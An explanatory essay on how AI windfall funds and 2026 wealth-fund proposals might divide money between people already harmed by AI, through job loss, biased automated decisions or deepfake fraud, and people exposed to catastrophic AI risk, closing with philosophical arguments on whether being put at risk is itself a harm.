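# Dividing AI windfall money between people already harmed by AI and people exposed to catastrophic AI risk

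## What money is to be divided, and who are the two groups?

Artificial intelligence may bring a few companies profits far beyond what firms normally earn. Researchers, politicians and some of the companies have proposed sharing part of that money widely. A windfall fund is money set aside for this purpose, whether it comes from a company's pledge, a tax or a public shareholding.

Most of the proposals explain at length how to fill such a fund but say little about who should be paid first. One group is people who have already lost something to an AI system in use, such as a job, a fair decision or their savings. The other group, perhaps everyone alive, faces some chance of a future catastrophe from more powerful systems. The order of payment would hardly matter if the fund were big enough, but in a smaller fund, any money spent on the second group would leave less for the first.

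### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits, meaning profits that a firm could not earn without an AI breakthrough big enough to transform the economy. Companies may be willing to sign while none has a serious prospect of such profits, because the promise then costs little in expectation. The low expected cost also helps directors justify the promise under American corporate law. They must serve the interests of the corporation, but courts judge a decision by how it looked when the directors made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the pledge to stock options, which can be cheap when a firm grants them and worth billions later.

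The obligation works like income tax, with brackets set as fractions of gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year). In one worked example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice owed | Profit falling in the slice | Amount owed |
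|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | none | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion for the year, a little under a tenth of its profit. That is about $60 for each person alive.

O'Keefe and colleagues give four purposes for the money. The first is to help with job loss. They imagine someone who "loses her job due to rapid advances in automation" and describe the clause as a kind of "unemployability insurance" that would support her through the change. The second is to limit inequality, since automation tends to raise the income of people who own capital, and few people own much of it. The other two are political stability and a stronger norm among developers of building AI for the common good. In their conclusion, O'Keefe and colleagues add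 another reason, writing that a world in which a few firms collect the windfall would be highly undesirable, partly because "humanity at large will have borne the risk of innovations along the way".

A laid-off worker who points to her lost wages and a person who has lost nothing but points to the risk of catastrophe can both cite the same short paper to support a claim. O'Keefe and colleagues want distributors of the money to be effective at "promoting the common good and/or addressing the specific downsides of advanced AI". They do not rank the two claims, and the "and/or" leaves open which should take priority. They leave the details to later research.

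### The proposals of 2026

By 2026 politicians in Washington had taken up the subject, and the talk had turned from pledges to shares.

In April, OpenAI published a set of policy ideas. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes the central one, a Public Wealth Fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens, whether or not AI had harmed them. OpenAI did not settle how to fill it, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested an annual tax of 2.5 percent of the market value of large companies, payable in shares. A smaller part of the plan is for people who have lost something. According to Particle News' *OpenAI releases policy blueprint urging robot taxes*, unemployment benefits and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people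 who have had to take a worse-paid job, would expand once AI job losses passed preset thresholds. None of this is a firm commitment, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces the plan, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, went much further on June 18. Under his U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI would issue new shares until the federal government held half of its equity. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value on services such as health care and housing and on direct payments to "the American people," who would not have to show a loss to qualify. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*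 that this would allow more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people.

It is less clear whether the fund would have the cash to pay. Roll Call reported in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) that the fund could not sell its shares, so the payments would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. The $1,000 is a percentage of what investors think the companies are worth, not of what the companies pay out. Roll Call also judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although President Trump had spoken of making the public "a partner" in the industry.

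In early July, the Financial Times reported a more modest version, in which OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of its shares. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman reportedly wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same fraction to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays each Alaska resident a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. Axios reported in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) that the talks were "very preliminary" and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. One option was to put the shares into Trump accounts, which are federal personal investment accounts. Here too, the intended recipients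 are American households in general.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, starts from the people who lose work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a June essay for wage insurance and, if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, for long-term income support for a significant part of the workforce. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for it. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) ties the response to the unemployment rate:

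- At around 5 percent, the government would open investment accounts for a widening circle of people, with early priority for workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anthropic concedes that such accounts grow slowly and would not cushion anyone who loses a job soon.
- At around 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to displaced workers who had used up their benefits, and to new entrants who could not find a first job.
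- Above any historical peak, universal basic income and AI wealth funds become candidates, though Anthropic says it is not ready to advocate specific policies for that case.

Under this scheme, cash goes first to people out of work and reaches everyone only if conditions get very bad. Anthropic acknowledges that broad schemes are simple but imprecise, while payments tied to displacement are better targeted but harder to run. It has committed $350 million, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but that money will fund research and a fellowship programme and will not go to either group.

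The windfall is still a forecast, and in late August the wealth fund was still an idea under debate. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspected that the fund's main effect might be to shield the AI companies from regulation and competition, and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had struggled to turn a profit.

All these plans were written for Americans, and their stated grounds are economic growth, common ownership and lost work. OpenAI lists the loss of control over powerful systems among the dangers ahead, but it proposes to address that danger with safeguards and new institutions, and it justifies the fund by the growth that AI will bring. None of the 2026 plans lists having been put at risk among its stated reasons for paying people. O'Keefe and colleagues did consider the rest of the world. They granted that a tax might be better overall than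 a private pledge, but they saw the ability to send money across borders as one of the pledge's main advantages.

### Realised harm and pure exposure

Realised harm is a loss that has already happened to a particular person because of a deployed AI system. The woman in the Windfall Clause paper who loses her job to automation is an example. Her loss has a date, a rough size in wages, and a cause that she can try to prove. (Whether the loss gives her a claim against anyone is a further matter, since her employer may have broken no rule.)

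Pure exposure means having been put at risk of a harm that has not occurred. The standard example comes from *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020). Bostrom and his colleagues assume for the sake of argument that developers may build machine superintelligence this century, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in every area, and that the attempt would carry some risk of human extinction. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of that risk like everybody else, though no one asked her and she cannot opt out. They argue that, in fairness, she should therefore get a matching share of the gains if the technology succeeds.

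From this case they draw a general rule, the Risk Compensation Principle. Under this principle, policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people whom others expose to risk, based on the probable harm. The principle applies most strongly where full payment after the event would be impossible or would not be made for some other reason, for instance because the victim is dead or the person responsible has too little money or insurance. Human extinction is the extreme case, because it would leave nobody to pay or be paid. The girl can be compensated for the risk only in a world where the disaster has not happened.

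Under the principle, policymakers need only "consider" compensation, and a footnote warns against applying it in a way that discourages useful experiments and inventions. An innovator who had to pay for all the risks she created for others, but was not rewarded for the benefits, might face worse incentives than one who neither paid for the risks nor was rewarded for the benefits.

The example and the rule also base payment on different things. In the example, the girl is due a share of the benefits if things go well, so she is something like a partner in a venture, and her payment would grow with the winnings. The rule instead provides compensation for probable harm, which would grow with the danger. If a technology were safe and hugely profitable, she would be due a lot under the example but almost nothing under the rule.

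The word "exposed" is also ambiguous. When Anthropic gives priority to the workers "most exposed" to AI, it means exposed to losing their jobs. A translator who still has all her clients is exposed in this sense, though she has not been harmed and the harm she risks is an ordinary misfortune. Bostrom and colleagues are concerned with exposure to catastrophe, which applies to at least every human alive when the dangerous transition occurs.

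The woman who lost her job is also exposed to catastrophic risk, as people harmed by AI normally are, so the two groups overlap. The exceptions are people such as a fraud victim who loses his savings to a scammer using an AI-generated voice and dies years before anyone builds a dangerous system. Claims for harm and claims for exposure compete for the money. The laid-off woman has both, while the girl in Azerbaijan has only a claim for exposure. If the fund pays for exposure first, the woman gets the same small sum as eight billion other people. If it pays for realised harm first, the girl has to wait, and the money may run out before she is paid.

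### Compensation, aid and a share in common wealth

A windfall fund could pay people for any of three reasons. Compensation is for a loss or a wrong, and its size depends on what the person lost or suffered. Aid is for people in need, whatever the cause. A dividend is people's share of something they own in common. The U.S. Senate bill cites Alaska's oil dividend, which paid $3,284 a person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, regardless of loss or need.

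Suppose the laid-off woman finds a better job after three months. She is no longer in need, so she no longer has a claim to aid. If she had a claim to compensation, she still has one for the three months of wages she lost. Her dividend is the same as if she had never lost the job.

The 2026 proposals mix these reasons. Sanders's bill mostly argues from common ownership, saying the public should share in AI's wealth because AI draws its value from humanity's accumulated books, songs, code and research. But the bill also alleges in its findings that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people. If that is true, the wrong would be a reason to compensate the people whose work the companies took. The payments, however, don't depend on whose work was taken. A novelist in Ohio whose books were used to train AI would get the same $1,000 as a neighbour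 who never wrote a line, and a novelist in France would get nothing.

Anthropic's monthly payments for basic needs are plainly aid. Wage insurance is harder to classify, because the payment depends on the size of the loss, as in compensation, but the government pays it and nobody has to have done anything wrong. In the most severe scenario, Anthropic would gradually move benefits away from people's former wages towards a common floor, which would turn a replacement for lost wages into aid. Anthropic argues that basing payments on past earnings becomes hard to defend once displacement lasts for years.

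Bostrom and colleagues also leave the choice open when they ask for "compensation or benefit-sharing" for everyone at risk. Benefit-sharing, such as a worldwide dividend, could reach the girl in Azerbaijan without anybody deciding whether being at risk is a loss, but to claim compensation she would first have to show that she had been harmed.

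## Which present-day AI harms give someone a claim?

People who have already lost something to an AI system find that step easier, but a loss alone does not always give them a claim. Their claim also depends on whether anyone wronged them, whether they can show that AI caused the loss, and whether somebody other than a windfall fund already owes them the money. The answers differ greatly between lost jobs, wrongful decisions and fraud.

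### Loss without wrong

Losing a job to automation is a real harm, and its effects may last. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who had left struggling firms still earned about 25 percent less years later than they otherwise would have.

It is harder to say who wronged her. An English court faced the question in 1410, when two Gloucester schoolmasters sued a rival for opening a school in the town. Competition had cut their fees from 40 pence a quarter to 12. The court accepted that they had lost money but awarded them nothing, because the rival had broken no law. Lawyers still call this *damnum absque injuria*, a loss without a legal wrong.

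John Stuart Mill thought that morality agreed with the law here. He wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever wins a job or a contest profits from someone else's disappointment, but that people in general do better if everyone may compete. Society therefore recognises "no right, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to protection from this kind of loss, unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. On this view, a publisher does not wrong its translator by replacing her with a cheaper AI model.

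The translator may have a different complaint if the developer took her translations without permission to train the model. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That money was for the copying, whether or not AI had hurt the author's career. A translator whose work was not in those libraries got nothing, even if she had lost all her clients to AI.

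The best-known reply to Mill's argument is his own, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). There he defended machinery as good for workers in the long run but conceded that almost every improvement puts some group out of work. He described these people as "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity" and thought lawmakers had no more legitimate concern than their interests. The two passages are compatible. The worker has no complaint against the company that replaced her, but the public allows the competition because it gains from it, and so may owe her part of the gain.

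The United States applied this idea to imports. From 1962, its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme paid for retraining and extra months of income support for people who had lost work to foreign competition, even though the foreign firms had wronged nobody. The programme stopped admitting new groups of workers in July 2022. Critics of such schemes ask why these workers should get more than people whose employer went bankrupt through bad management, since both have the same bills to pay. This objection is hard to answer if the payments are meant as aid. It is weaker against a windfall fund than against a trade programme, because the fund's money would come from the same technology that displaced the workers, but this holds only for people who really did lose their jobs to AI.

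### Who lost a job to AI?

The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks and split them into fifths. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

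Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent. The gap among young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs.

The evidence that AI caused the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs is mixed. The gap remains when technology firms and computer jobs are excluded, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them. But the gap shrinks after accounting for education, and it is larger in this payroll sample than in national surveys. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also diverged somewhat before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they have not estimated AI's causal effect.

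France shows a similar pattern to America. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where AI could most easily do or help with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But people who already had jobs mostly kept them. Fewer contracts were ending, and total employment at firms that reported heavy use of AI did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

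Canadian data suggest that youth hiring can fall for reasons other than AI. Statistics Canada compared hiring in the six months before November 2022 with hiring in the six months before August 2026. According to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 3.2 to 3 percent in the jobs that AI could most easily take over, and from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI. Hiring for coding-heavy jobs also fell, from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but the rate had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. In an earlier paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the end of the pandemic,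 rapid population change or the trade dispute with the United States.

Call centres may be the likeliest place to find people who have lost their jobs to AI. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no year-on-year falls from 2009 until then. Other office work kept growing in the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs examined, so a general slump is a poor explanation. Of the call centre workers in those countries who changed jobs, only 10.8 percent moved into better-paid work in technical support, customer success, or software and data. Half moved into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

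Even so, the decline is not universal. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes a Philippine outsourcing industry, covering call centres and much other work, that employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing. Where jobs are lost, AI may be only part of the reason. TP, one of the largest call centre operators, is seeking €150 million to €170 million in yearly savings from what Revelio Labs describes as "an AI and cost-reduction program". A worker who lost her job under that programme could not easily find out whether AI or other cost-cutting was responsible.

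Employers may also give the wrong reason for a dismissal. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), reports that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, but adds that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies with other causes. If a fund paid everyone whose dismissal letter mentioned AI, employers would have reason to mention it more often, since they would then lose less goodwill when they dismissed people.

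The problem is worse for young people who were never hired. Suppose 500 people apply to a company that hires 81 graduates because of AI, instead of 100. The company turns away 419 applicants rather than 400, and nobody can tell which 19 lost a job to AI. If all the rejected applicants are equally likely to be among the 19, each has a chance of about 4.5 percent, but a civil court would normally require more than 50 percent. All 419 would lose their cases, including the 19 who would have been hired without AI.

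A fund could pay each of the 419 applicants 4.5 percent of the value of a job. The total would be correct, but 400 of the applicants would receive money for a loss they never had. Paying for realised harm this way would look much like paying for exposure.

Trade Adjustment Assistance avoided part of this difficulty by certifying groups of workers. The Department of Labor decided whether imports had "contributed importantly" to layoffs at a workplace, so the workers there did not each have to prove they would otherwise have kept their jobs. An AI fund could do the same for call centres or translation agencies. Group certification would help graduates much less, because they have no workplace to certify.

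### Wrongful decisions

A person whom an automated system wrongly accuses of fraud, or turns away because of her race, has suffered more than a competitive loss. Someone has usually broken a law, the decision is often on record, and governments and companies have already paid large sums in such cases. But the largest payments had less to do with AI than is commonly thought.

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by simple averaging, without AI. Between 2015 and 2019 the welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits, the agency would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight and send her a bill, even though she had truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits.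 The agency unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The government agreed in 2020 to refund or cancel the debts and pay an additional A$112 million, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

AI played a secondary part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that scored benefit applications from 2013 onwards and sent the riskiest to officials for checking. The model gave applicants a higher risk score if they did not have Dutch nationality. But officials applied the most damaging rule, which could require parents to repay a whole year of benefits over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The state has since recognised around 40,000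 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000, whether the model or an official picked them out. These payments total at least €1.2 billion.

This is right, because the Dutch parents' complaint is that the state treated them unjustly, and they don't need to prove that an algorithm was the cause. A fund reserved for victims of AI would still have to determine the cause, so it would pay one mother and turn away a neighbour who had suffered the same injustice from a human being.

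In the United States, people have brought cases against companies over scoring and screening software. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a reference from her landlord of 17 years and a housing voucher that would cover much of the rent. The building's managers rejected her because of a low score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She and other tenants argued in a class action that SafeRent's scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by giving too much weight to credit history and ignoring the vouchers. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.275 million without admitting fault, and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders in this way for five years unless outside experts validated the method. The suit covered more than 400 tenants, so the payment came to less than $5,700 each before lawyers' fees.

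*Mobley v. Workday* could be a far larger case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and none of them hired him. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, so probably no one had read the application. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let Mobley pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40, but did not decide whether the software was biased. Workday said that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. If Mobley and the others do prove bias, they will face the same problem as the 419 graduates, because most rejected applicants would not have got the job under a fair system either. But they would have a complaint that the graduates lack, because the law entitles applicants to fair consideration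 even if they would not have been hired.

People with these claims do not usually need a windfall fund. The Australian and Dutch states were able to pay, and a company that sells discriminatory software should pay for the damage it causes. If the fund paid instead, the company would avoid the expense and less money would be left for everyone else waiting for it. The fund would be useful when the company is bankrupt or out of reach in another country.

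### Fraud

Victims of AI scams have suffered a crime, and their bank statements usually show the loss. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with deepfakes of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues, then made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims of online crime, put total reported losses for 2025 at nearly $21 billion. Some 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, which is about 4 percent of the total and around $40,000 per complaint. The true share could easily be higher, because victims often don't recognise a good fake and many never report anything. The share caused by AI could also be lower, because some of these people would have fallen for the same story from a human caller. The figure of $40 billion a year by 2027, which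 often appears in the press, is a forecast that the consulting firm Deloitte made in 2024.

The criminal is at fault and owes all the money, but the police rarely find him, and when they do, he has often spent it. Victims therefore try to recover the money from two other parties who had some part in the loss.

One party that may be responsible is the company that made the voice-cloning tool. Such tools have honest uses, such as restoring a voice lost to illness, and a toolmaker is not normally responsible for every crime its customers commit. The case against the company is stronger if it left out cheap precautions. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no technical safeguard to ensure the speaker had consented. A scammer could use any of those four to clone a stranger's voice from a recording found online.

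The other is the bank, which is well placed to notice a strange transfer and delay it, though it neither told the lie nor built the tool. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. American federal law requires banks to refund transfers that a thief makes from a customer's account, but usually not transfers that a customer is tricked into making. So if a fraudster uses a cloned voice to trick a retired man in Leeds into sending £20,000 of his savings, he will probably get nearly all of it back, while a retired man in Ohio who loses the same amount in the same way may get nothing.

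The man in Ohio has a better claim on a fund than most people, because he has suffered a wrong and nobody else will pay. But his neighbour, who lost as much to a caller who imitated a voice without AI, has suffered the same wrong. The argument for paying only the first man has to be that AI companies earned money from the tool that harmed him. This argument fails if the scammer ran a free model on his own computer, since nobody earned a windfall from that.

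### Paying without proof of fault

Several legal scholars have proposed no-fault compensation for victims of AI. A claimant would have to show that a certain kind of product caused her a certain kind of injury, and would be paid even if nobody was careless. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics gives an example of why this might help. A firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's openly released model, and the chatbot gives out false health information. The local firm is probably liable, but whether the American company is also liable is unsettled. To prove fault, a patient would have to work out which of the two made the mistake, in a system that neither company fully understands.

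In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, Tran (2025) discusses regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products under official supervision with temporary exemptions from some rules. A firm in a sandbox can do everything the regulator asked and still injure someone. Tran proposes a state-backed compensation scheme like those for rare vaccine injuries. International bodies ran such a scheme for COVID-19 vaccines, and it could pay people even in conflict zones and countries with weak courts.

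The main objection is that relying on taxpayers could make the public cover losses from technology that companies profit from. As Tran acknowledges, vaccines protect the public, while companies build AI largely for profit. Taxpayer funding might also make the companies less careful. Far fewer scholars support full state funding than support the no-fault idea itself.

A windfall fund would meet much of this objection because its money would come from AI profits. But it would make companies more careful only if those that caused more harm paid in more, and none of the proposed funds works that way. One way around this is to have the fund pay only after other sources have paid. Under the US nuclear liability law of 1957, which Tran discusses as a possible model, reactor operators first had to buy roughly $50 million to $65 million of private insurance, and the government covered damage above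 that. An AI company's insurer could likewise pay ordinary claims and leave the very large ones to the fund.

Existing law does not cover all of these harms. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. But it allows compensation only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A lost job, a discriminatory refusal or stolen savings would not by itself qualify.

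No-fault schemes also do little to solve the problem of causation. The 419 graduates need to be excused from proving that they lost the job because of AI, not from proving fault, since there wasn't any. The American vaccine programme excuses some claimants from proving causation. It publishes a table of injuries, each with a time limit, and presumes that the vaccine caused any listed injury that begins within the limit. This works fairly well because the listed injuries are rare and a doctor can recognise them. Unemployment is common and has many causes, so presuming that AI caused it would mean paying many people whom AI hadn't affected.

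### Unequal claims

People harmed by AI therefore differ in how much they can prove and how much they need a windfall fund, and those with the strongest evidence tend to need it least. A Robodebt victim can show a loss, a broken law and a letter with her name on it, and her government has agreed to pay. A graduate who cannot find a first job may need help badly, and nobody else owes her compensation, but she cannot identify a wrongdoer or show that AI was the cause. The man in Ohio is one of the few who can show a clear wrong and have no one else to compensate them.

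So a rule that the harmed come first would cover at least two different obligations. The fund would compensate the man in Ohio for a wrong that the wrongdoer will not repair. It could offer the graduate aid, or the share in the public's gain that Mill thought displaced workers should have, without requiring her to prove that AI took her particular job. But the girl in Azerbaijan can also ask for aid if she is poor, and for a share of the gain, so those grounds do not automatically put the graduate ahead of her.

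## Is being put at risk a harm in itself?

The girl in Azerbaijan would also have a claim to compensation if being put at risk were itself a loss. Philosophers usually test this idea on a case in which the risk has no further effects. Bowen (2022), in *But You Could Have Hurt Me!*, imagines a woman asleep in bed whose housemate points a revolver at her and plays Russian roulette. The chamber is empty, and the housemate leaves content and never does it again. We can also suppose that the woman never finds out.

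Almost everyone thinks the housemate did something terrible. It is harder to say that she harmed the sleeper, who wakes up just as she would have anyway. The housemate may have wronged the sleeper without causing her any loss, which is the reverse of what happened to the Gloucester schoolmasters in 1410.

Writers in this debate call the supposed harm of being at risk a "risk harm" and the injury or loss that may result an "outcome harm". Bowen defines an event as harming someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Others follow the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined harm as a setback to something in which a person has a legitimate stake, such as her health or her freedom from coercion. On either definition, anyone who thinks the housemate harmed the sleeper has to name something the sleeper lost.

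The answer affects who can ask for money. Many people think that wrongdoers owe compensation only to those they have harmed, so if risk is a harm, far more conduct calls for compensation, as Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, points out. (Whether someone could deserve payment without having been harmed is a separate question.)

### What the sleeper might have lost

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, holds that the sleeper had an interest in being free of unwanted risk and lost that freedom. She gives the example of a passenger on an airline that neglects its planes. One of the two engines fails in mid-flight, but the plane lands safely, and the passenger learns of the failure only afterwards. Finkelstein thinks the passenger is worse off than people who flew in sound planes. She writes that such a harm "does not evaporate the moment it is clear no outcome harm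 will result" (quoted in Adler 2025, *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*).

Her premises are that people prefer not to be at risk and that a person whose preference is frustrated is worse off for it. Bowen disputes the second premise with the case of Dan, who wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan never goes. He is no better off, because he wanted the snow only for the skiing. Bowen argues that the wish to avoid risk is normally of this kind. People object to having a gun pointed at them because they don't want to be shot, so a sleeper who wakes up unhurt has what she really cared about.

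A few people may want safety for its own sake, and Finkelstein's argument could work for them. But it would then imply, oddly, that the housemate harms a sleeper who has this unusual wish but not one who just wants to stay alive. The other premise has exceptions too. A newborn on the faulty plane has no preferences about risk, and a thrill-seeker might enjoy the flight more if he knew about the engine.

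Critics also object that the argument would make too many acts harmful. Almost everything people do puts somebody else at slight risk, so a woman driving carefully to work would harm every pedestrian she passed. Finkelstein's supporters could accept this and say that the harms are tiny, but accepting it weakens the connection between harming people and having something to answer for. Zhou (2024) tries to revive the preference account in *Undesirably risky affairs* and to answer the charge that there is no such thing as a risk harm.

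The girl in Azerbaijan has no opinion about AI because she has never heard of it. She presumably wants to go on living, and so far she has.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk can itself be a harm because it can reduce people's autonomy by leaving them with fewer safe options. In his view, people can run their own lives only if they have enough acceptable options, and a risk can remove one without anyone noticing. A hidden trap, for example, makes a path unsafe even for a walker who happens to turn the other way. Oberdiek gives the example of a bullet that flies just past your head. One step to the left would have killed you, so for that moment you were less free to move than you thought.

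Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, replies that someone might fire at a person in a coma. The shot does not change her options, because she cannot move, yet it is surely no more acceptable than firing at someone who can. Even a victim who could have moved would hardly describe an attempted murder as a loss of options.

The sleeper is not choosing anything either. Oberdiek could answer that a bullet would have taken away all her future choices. This is true, but the chamber was empty, so she still has them. Bowen compares this to someone secretly locking one of two doors when you were going to take the other anyway. You may have lost something at the first choice, but you choose as freely as before in the next room.

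Oberdiek's account also makes it hard to explain why the size of a risk matters. It relies on the bare possibility of harm, which is present whether a trap works one time in two or one time in 200. A fund that paid people for lost options would therefore have no obvious reason to pay more for a bigger risk.

In any case, the trap is a poor model for an AI catastrophe, because a trap makes one identifiable path unsafe. The girl can still finish school, marry or move to Baku. A catastrophe would end all of these plans, but the risk of a catastrophe does not take any particular plan away from her.

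Placani herself thinks that some risks do harm, but for a different reason. She limits her claim to cases where people put others in danger on purpose, without their consent and with the aim of hurting them. In her view, everyone has an interest in being treated as a moral equal. A would-be killer treats his victim as a target, which sets back the victim's interest in dignity before anyone knows whether the bullet will hit. In one of Placani's examples, a daughter aims at her mother from a distance but does not shoot because a car blocks her view. Placani argues that the mother is still worse off.

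Rowe objects that a person can be insulted without being put at risk. Suppose a woman aims a revolver at a man, hoping to kill him. She believes she has loaded one live round and left the other five chambers empty, but the round is a blank. When she pulls the trigger, she shows as much contempt for his life as she would have with a live round, yet there was no chance of his being shot. If his dignity has been harmed, the harm came from her attempt rather than from any risk to him.

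Placani's argument also applies to very few of the people who create risks. She sets aside anyone who creates a danger without wanting a victim, such as the organiser of a drag race who puts obstacles on the track to make it more exciting. The housemate with the revolver may belong with him if she was playing for the thrill. AI developers are even further from Placani's central case, since they would much prefer that nothing went wrong. She allows that reckless and negligent risks can also offend dignity but does not try to say which. A company that gambles with the girl's life for profit, without asking her, may insult her, but her complaint would then be about the company's attitude, and it would be just as good if the system had been safe all along.

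### What a chance consists of

The best-known argument on the other side comes from the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. It treats a probability as a frequency, meaning the share of cases in some group that end badly. Adler illustrates this with Felix, a married man of 60 who smokes, eats meat and exercises. The share of smokers who have heart attacks is one number and the share of people who exercise is another. Felix belongs to both groups, and neither number is simply "his" risk. Perry's argument then runs as follows:

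1. A frequency exists only relative to a group of cases, and every event belongs to many groups.
2. The only group with a good claim to be the right one is the narrowest, in which all the cases share every fact that affects the result.
3. If causes fully determine results, harm follows either always or never in that group.
4. A person at risk therefore either suffers the outcome harm or suffers nothing, and the risk is not a further loss.

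In the sleeper's case, the narrowest group consists of trigger pulls with an empty chamber under the hammer, none of which kills anyone.

The third step fails if some events are truly random. Adler doubts that this would show that risk is itself a harm, since it is hard to see why a frequency between zero and one should by itself take anything good out of a life. Somebody could also reject the second step and use a less specific group, such as passengers on badly maintained planes. But whether the flight harmed a passenger would then depend on how one described it, which isn't true of an ordinary harm such as a stab wound. The same passenger might face a 50 percent chance of death as someone on a faulty plane and a 5 percent chance as someone flying on a Thursday. If she wanted to avoid a 50 percent risk, the flight would harm her under the first description but not the second.

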